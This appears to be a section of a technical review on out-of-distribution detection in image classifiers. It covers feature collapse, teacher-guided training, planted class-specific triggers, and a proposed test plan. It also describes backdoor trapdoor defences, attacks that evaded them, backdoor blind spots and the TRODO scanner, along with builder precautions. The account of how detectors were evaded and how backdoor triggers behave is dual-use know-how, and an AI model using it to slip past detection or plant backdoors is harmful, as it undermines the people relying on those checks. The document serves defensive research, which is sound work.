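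*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a proof that, in an idealised model of training, the learned features keep no information about the domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how far this happens in real networks. They used eight single-domain datasets, including satellite images, tissue samples, food and yoga poses, and counted the directions in which a network's features vary:

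effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i. If the variance is spread evenly over eight directions, the effective rank is 8. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but on the satellite images, with seven training classes, their effective rank was only 8.1. On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. The other two, rocks and household waste, vary much more within each class, and their features collapsed much less.

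The collapse is rarely complete. In 28 of 30 tests on those six datasets, unfamiliar images still had more variation than familiar ones outside the main feature directions. This may explain why the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 91% on images from other domains even after ordinary training. The paper's theorem also overstates the loss. If all familiar features lie at one point and an unfamiliar feature lies 0.1 outside the class directions, their nearest-neighbour scores differ by 0.1, but the theorem's upper bound is 0.04. The general argument still holds, because the difference shrinks as the features collapse.

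Yang and colleagues restore some of the lost information with a teacher, a second network that has seen many kinds of image. They use DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and leave its weights unchanged:

1. Run the training images through the teacher and average its features for each class.
2. Remove the directions that separate those class averages. What remains describes things like style, texture and lighting.
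3. Train the classifier with cross-entropy, and train an extra head to predict the remainder from the classifier's features. The second loss is 1 minus the cosine between the prediction and the remainder.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra head before use.

The results below are for a ResNet-50, averaged over the eight datasets. The "same domain" columns use classes held out from training, such as an unseen type of tissue.

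| Detection score | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, with teacher | Same domain, ordinary | Same domain, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 91.21% | 95.57% | 72.35% | 77.57% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.44% | 92.41% | 72.18% | 72.93% |
| Free energy | 81.74% | 85.43% | 72.88% | 76.98% |
| Softmax confidence | 80.99% | 84.32% | 73.02% | 76.62% |

For the Mahalanobis score, the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of images from other domains fell from 25.6% to 13.9%. The teacher alone achieved 1.1%, so the training closed about half the gap. On held-out classes from the same domain, the rate fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, which is still too high for most uses. The teacher alone did worse there, at 81.2%, because its features don't separate the classes well.

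Clean accuracy improved on average, although it fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses. Much of the gain depended on the architecture. When the classifier was a DINOv2 network, the Mahalanobis rate on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues think a teacher of the same design adds less. However, the same network improved by 9 points with the free-energy score, so the result again depended on pairing the right score with the network.

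### Gaps in the tests of planted signals

Both experiments with class-specific triggers come close to this single-domain case, because every image, familiar or unfamiliar, is a face. By OpenOOD's definition the unfamiliar images are near, which is the harder and more useful test. But the experiments don't show what happens when someone submits a landscape or a screenshot. The cartoons may help a little, because the network has to keep whatever features distinguish them from one another, but the training doesn't require it to keep the features that distinguish a face from a landscape.

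The table summarises the published tests. A dash means that no such test seems to exist.

| Method | Familiar data | Architecture | Near inputs | Far inputs | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class triggers | generated faces, 5 classes | EfficientNet-B4 | unknown generators | – | – |
| Class triggers | edited faces, 11 classes | EfficientNet-B4 | unknown edits | – | – |
| Added pattern | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-40-2 | CIFAR-100 | scenes, textures, house numbers | 5 |
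| Added pattern | CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40-2 | – | scenes, textures, house numbers | – |
| Added pattern | ImageNet | WideResNet-40-2, vision transformer | – | scenes, textures, house numbers | – |
| Outlier exposure, for comparison | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | OpenOOD | OpenOOD | 3 |

The most serious gap in the tests of class triggers is that Wang and colleagues used only one architecture. They tested the method on three splits of each task, which varies the known classes somewhat, but the splits overlap. Another gap is that the baseline probably lacked mixup.

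The added pattern has been tested more widely, but mostly on far inputs. Wang and colleagues, who introduced it, found that it helped less on near inputs and on the vision transformer. The main results of OpenOOD v1.5 include neither method.

### A minimal test plan

The smallest useful experiment would train four versions of each network: ordinary, with mixup, with triggers, and with both. Comparing them would show what the triggers add with and without mixup. The operator can learn the added pattern on the two versions without triggers, so testing it doesn't require training another network.

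| Choice | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Familiar data | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and satellite images |
| Architectures | ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer |
| Runs | 5 seeds for each version |
| Near inputs | OpenOOD's near sets, and held-out classes of satellite image |
| Far inputs | OpenOOD's far sets |
| Changed familiar inputs | blurred and compressed test images |
| Scores | highest logit, backdoor logit, combined score, nearest-neighbour distance |
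| Measures | clean accuracy, AUROC, FPR95 and OSCR, for each unfamiliar dataset |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are useful to compare because they have the same image size and the same total number of training images. If a tenth of each batch carried mismatched triggers, 100 passes through the data would include about 5,600 examples of each mismatched pairing for CIFAR-10, nearly as many as in the generator experiments, but only about 50 for CIFAR-100. If the triggers worked on CIFAR-10 and failed on CIFAR-100, the shortage of examples would be the likely cause, which could be tested by training longer on CIFAR-100.

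The satellite images test for single-domain collapse. Researchers should compare the networks' effective ranks as well as their AUROCs, because a planted signal could improve detection without restoring the features lost in the collapse.

The plan also needs a control that the *BOSC* experiments lacked, using networks trained without triggers. This control blends test images with unused cartoons and averages the predicted class's logit over the blended images. If it performs as well as the combined score, the backdoor is unnecessary.

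The researchers should fix all settings before looking at the test results, using OpenOOD's tuning outliers or, for the satellite images, a separate held-out class. They should also decide in advance what counts as success. A reasonable standard is a gain of at least 1 point in near AUROC over the same recipe without triggers, on every dataset and with both architectures, and a loss of clean accuracy of at most 0.5 points.

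Five runs should be enough to judge most of this. If the new networks vary as much between runs as Genç and colleagues' cross-entropy networks did, the 95% margin of error on a difference would be about 0.6 points for near AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for far AUROC on CIFAR-100. For clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 it would be about 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect a loss like the one on edited faces.

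The full plan takes 120 training runs, covering three datasets, two architectures, four versions and five seeds. A cautious team could begin with the 20 runs for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. If triggers add nothing to mixup there, the team should try the second architecture before the larger datasets, to check whether the failure is specific to ResNet-18.

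## What a planted trigger does to security

The tests so far used unfamiliar images that nobody had altered to fool a detector. A working system may also face people who want it to fail, such as someone who spreads generated images and has a reason to mislead a classifier that identifies the images' source. A planted trigger can help catch such people, but it may also give them something to exploit.

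### Trapdoors for crafted inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network mislabel it. The attacker usually searches step by step for small pixel changes that raise the probability of the label they want. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed planting triggers, which they call trapdoors, to attract that search. A trapdoor makes a wrong label unusually easy to reach, and the defender then looks for inputs that resemble a trapdoor.

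To protect every label, the builder follows four steps:

1. Choose a trigger Δₜ for each label t, such as five small squares of random noise blended in at 10% strength.
2. Add the trigger to training images of other classes, give those images the label t, and train on them together with the clean images.
3. Average the trained network's features over many images that carry the trigger. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
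4. When the network gives a new input the label t, compute the cosine between the input's features and the signature of t. Reject the input if the cosine is above a threshold.

The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An attacker normally has to find an accidental weakness in the network. Training in a trapdoor creates a small change that produces the wrong label when added to almost any image, so the attacker's search should lead to that change.

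Shan and colleagues tried six standard attacks whose users knew nothing about the trapdoors. They set the threshold to reject 5% of ordinary images.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, trapdoors | Crafted inputs caught, worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0% |
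| Faces | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8% |

The accuracy losses are similar to the 0.6 points that class-specific triggers cost on edited faces. They look small, but the error rate on the face task doubled, from 0.6% to 1.2%. (The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of training images with a trapdoor, so anyone rebuilding the method would have to tune it.)

The face network also learned 1,283 triggers, each of which worked on at least 97% of images. This is only partial evidence that a network can learn class-specific triggers, which are harder to learn because each must work on one class and fail on all the others.

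Shan and colleagues also prove that if a crafted input's features resemble those of a trapdoored image, the classifier will probably give it the label the attacker wants. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the attacker's search will lead to the trapdoor, so that part of the argument depends on experiments.

### Attackers who know about the trapdoors

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the basic honeypot defence's detection rate to 0%, even with a threshold that rejected 10% of ordinary images. The AUROC for detecting crafted inputs fell to 2%, so they nearly always looked less suspicious than ordinary ones. The work took two and a half hours. The defence also failed when the attacker didn't know the signatures.

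Shan and colleagues included attacks by Carlini in their final paper and tried two countermeasures. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the trapdoors succeeded nearly 90% of the time. Comparing only a random 5% of the features cut that rate to about 40%. Planting several trapdoors per label helped only slightly.

The random sampling didn't stop attacks either. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, tested it on CIFAR-10, where attacks had reportedly succeeded 2% of the time. Their own attack succeeded 100% of the time. An input counted as a success only if it got the intended wrong label and passed a detector that rejected 5% of ordinary images. With a threshold that rejected half of all ordinary images, they still report a 93% success rate. Shan's team confirmed that the crafted inputs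 evaded the detector.

He, Zhu and colleagues got past several variants of the defence while treating the detector as a black box (*Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*). *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) reports a successful attack on DARCY, which applies trapdoors to text classifiers. Trapdoors may still catch people who reuse standard attack tools, but a builder can't rely on them against anyone who has studied the design.

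### Why crafted inputs are a different problem

An attacker makes a crafted input by adjusting an image, usually a familiar one, until the system fails, whereas nobody has adjusted an unfamiliar input. A trapdoor detector therefore catches crafted inputs by rejecting any that produce the planted reaction, while a class-trigger detector catches unfamiliar inputs by rejecting any that don't. A photo of a truck probably wouldn't resemble any trapdoor in an animal classifier, so the trapdoor detector would let it through.

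Average detection results are also a poor measure of security against an adversary, who may need only one success. If a detector accepts 10% of unfamiliar images, someone who submits 20 of them, chosen independently, has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted without altering any pixels.

Deliberate changes do far more damage. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, reprint an earlier study's results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. With softmax confidence as the score, a vision transformer's AUROC fell from 97.5% on unaltered images to 0.2% when an attacker slightly altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar ones. The best result under attack was 41.5%, which is worse than chance, and it came from a network trained to resist such changes.

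None of those detectors used a planted trigger, so the weakness isn't specific to triggers, but there is little reason to think triggers remove it. Wang and colleagues tested their class-specific triggers on images altered by ordinary processing, such as compression, and don't seem to have tried images crafted to raise the detection score.

### Blind spots in backdoored classifiers

The main security objection to planting a trigger is that it may give unfamiliar inputs new ways to pass as familiar. Mirzaei and colleagues found regions where this happens, which they call "blind spots", in classifiers with malicious backdoors. When they laid the attackers' triggers over images unlike anything in the training data, such as random noise, softmax confidence rose well above its level in a clean classifier. The effect appeared with many kinds of trigger.

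They used it to build TRODO, a scanner that looks for a hidden backdoor without knowing the trigger:

1. Make unfamiliar images by heavily distorting some familiar ones. If no training images are available, distort photos from Tiny ImageNet instead.
2. Record the classifier's confidence in each distorted image.
3. Alter each image slightly to raise that confidence as far as possible within a fixed limit.
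4. Average the increases, and flag the classifier if the average exceeds a threshold set using a clean one.

The benchmark covered five image datasets and two labelling rules. For each combination, Mirzaei and colleagues scanned 160 clean ResNet-18 networks and 160 backdoored ones (20 for each of eight attacks), so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the backdoor does | Best earlier scanner | TRODO without training images | TRODO |
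|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every class to one label | 79.3% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| Sends each class to a label of its own | 76.1% | 79.2% | 87.5% |

TRODO averaged 92.7% accuracy on backdoors with blended triggers, the type most similar to the faint cartoons in *BOSC*. It was less accurate on TrojAI, a public benchmark, ranging from 61% to 86% across rounds. Training a backdoored network to evade the scanner lowered its accuracy from the 87.5% in the table to 75.9%.

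These percentages measure how often the scanner classifies a network correctly, not how many unfamiliar images a backdoored network accepts. They are indirect evidence that a backdoor makes it easier to raise the network's confidence on an unfamiliar image by altering the image. They don't show that a backdoored network accepts more unaltered images from unknown classes.

In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) demonstrated backdoor attacks on outlier detection itself. They say ordinary backdoors have a comparatively small effect on detection.

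Planting fewer triggers may not remove the blind spots. TRODO was right 88.8% of the time when 1% of the training images carried a trigger, and 90.7% of the time at the usual 10%. The share of matching triggers in *BOSC* is also about 10%.

Mirzaei and colleagues also offer a theorem in which a network's vulnerability grows at least in proportion to the share of triggered images and the strength of the trigger. This can't be true for strong triggers, as a simple case shows. Take a linear model with one input and one weight. The clean inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a target of 0. For every ten of them, there is one input shifted by a trigger of size t, with a target of 1. The least-squares weight is

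w = 0.1t / (1 + 0.1(1 + t²))

Vulnerability, as they define it, is proportional to the size of w. That size is 0.08 at t = 1, 0.15 at t = 3 and 0.03 at t = 30. Flynn and colleagues proved a similar rise and fall for the response to a trigger. A builder therefore can't assume that the faintest trigger is the safest.

### Whether a builder's own triggers create blind spots

Class-specific triggers should pose less of a security risk than a typical malicious backdoor, because training on mismatched examples penalises a network that reacts to the trigger alone. The results on unknown generators also suggest that the network usually reacts less strongly to the trigger on unfamiliar faces.

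But TRODO also detected backdoors whose target label depends on the class of the image, so tying the reaction to class features evidently doesn't remove every detectable trace of a backdoor. The premise that unfamiliar inputs match no trigger is also unproved.

A blind spot could also be easier to exploit in a class-trigger system. An attacker has to supply the trigger for a malicious backdoor, but a class-trigger detector itself lays every trigger over every input. If noise overlaid with a cartoon trigger activates the backdoor class, an outsider could get noise accepted without ever seeing the cartoon. The single pattern that an operator adds to a finished model doesn't carry this particular risk, because it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

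Nobody seems to have published the direct test needed to settle this question. A builder could train one network with only matching triggers and another with both matching and mismatched ones, then lay each cartoon over noise, blank images, unrelated photos and images from unknown classes, and record the backdoor logit. The builder could then allow small alterations, as TRODO does, and measure how much the combined detection score rises. If mismatched examples prevent blind spots, both the logits and the increases should be much smaller in the second network. Repeating the test on an ordinary network, with softmax confidence as the basis for comparison, would show how much of the weakness exists without any trigger.

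### Precautions for a builder

Both the triggers and the network need to stay private, because keeping only the trigger secret is weak protection. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, showed that someone with access to a backdoored network can find substitute triggers that work as well as the original or better, without having the original trigger or the training data. Their experiments used small patches, and they note that the method doesn't apply directly to blended triggers, so it's unclear how well *BOSC*'s cartoons would resist a similar search.

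Keeping the weights private would make an attacker's job harder, at least with the six attacks used in the trapdoor experiments. Inputs crafted with those attacks on an ordinary network fooled its trapdoored counterpart at most 3% of the time.

A leaked class-specific trigger could also cause wrong labels. If an outsider adds the trigger of class 2 to a class 2 image before submitting it, the system may choose another class, because a matching trigger suppresses the image's own class. The operator can check for this without an extra run, because the system already runs every image once without adding a trigger. If the backdoor class wins on that first pass, someone may have tampered with the image.

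The system should apply the triggers itself after the input arrives, so that users never need a copy. It should return only a label or a rejection, since detailed scores would help someone adjust an input until it passes. Limiting repeated submissions also makes it harder to succeed by trying many images. These measures don't stop an attacker who already has the network and the triggers, because they can repeat the blending themselves.

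The builder should scan for unintended reactions by trying every trigger on unfamiliar material before release and after any retraining. Finding someone else's backdoor is harder when the network already contains planted triggers. Neural Cleanse, a scanner that looks for a few labels that are unusually easy to reach, missed all the trapdoors when Shan and colleagues planted one for every label. In a class-trigger network, the deliberate backdoor class might set off such a scanner every time. It would be better to compare the network with one that the builder has trained on trusted data with the same triggers.

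Testing should assume an adversary who knows the design, so the testers should have the weights, the triggers, the scoring formula and the threshold. They should try to get unfamiliar inputs accepted and familiar ones mislabelled, and report how often they succeed at the threshold the system will use. They should also design attacks for this particular detector, because standard attacks can overstate how well a defence works. Trapdoors looked at least 94% effective against them.
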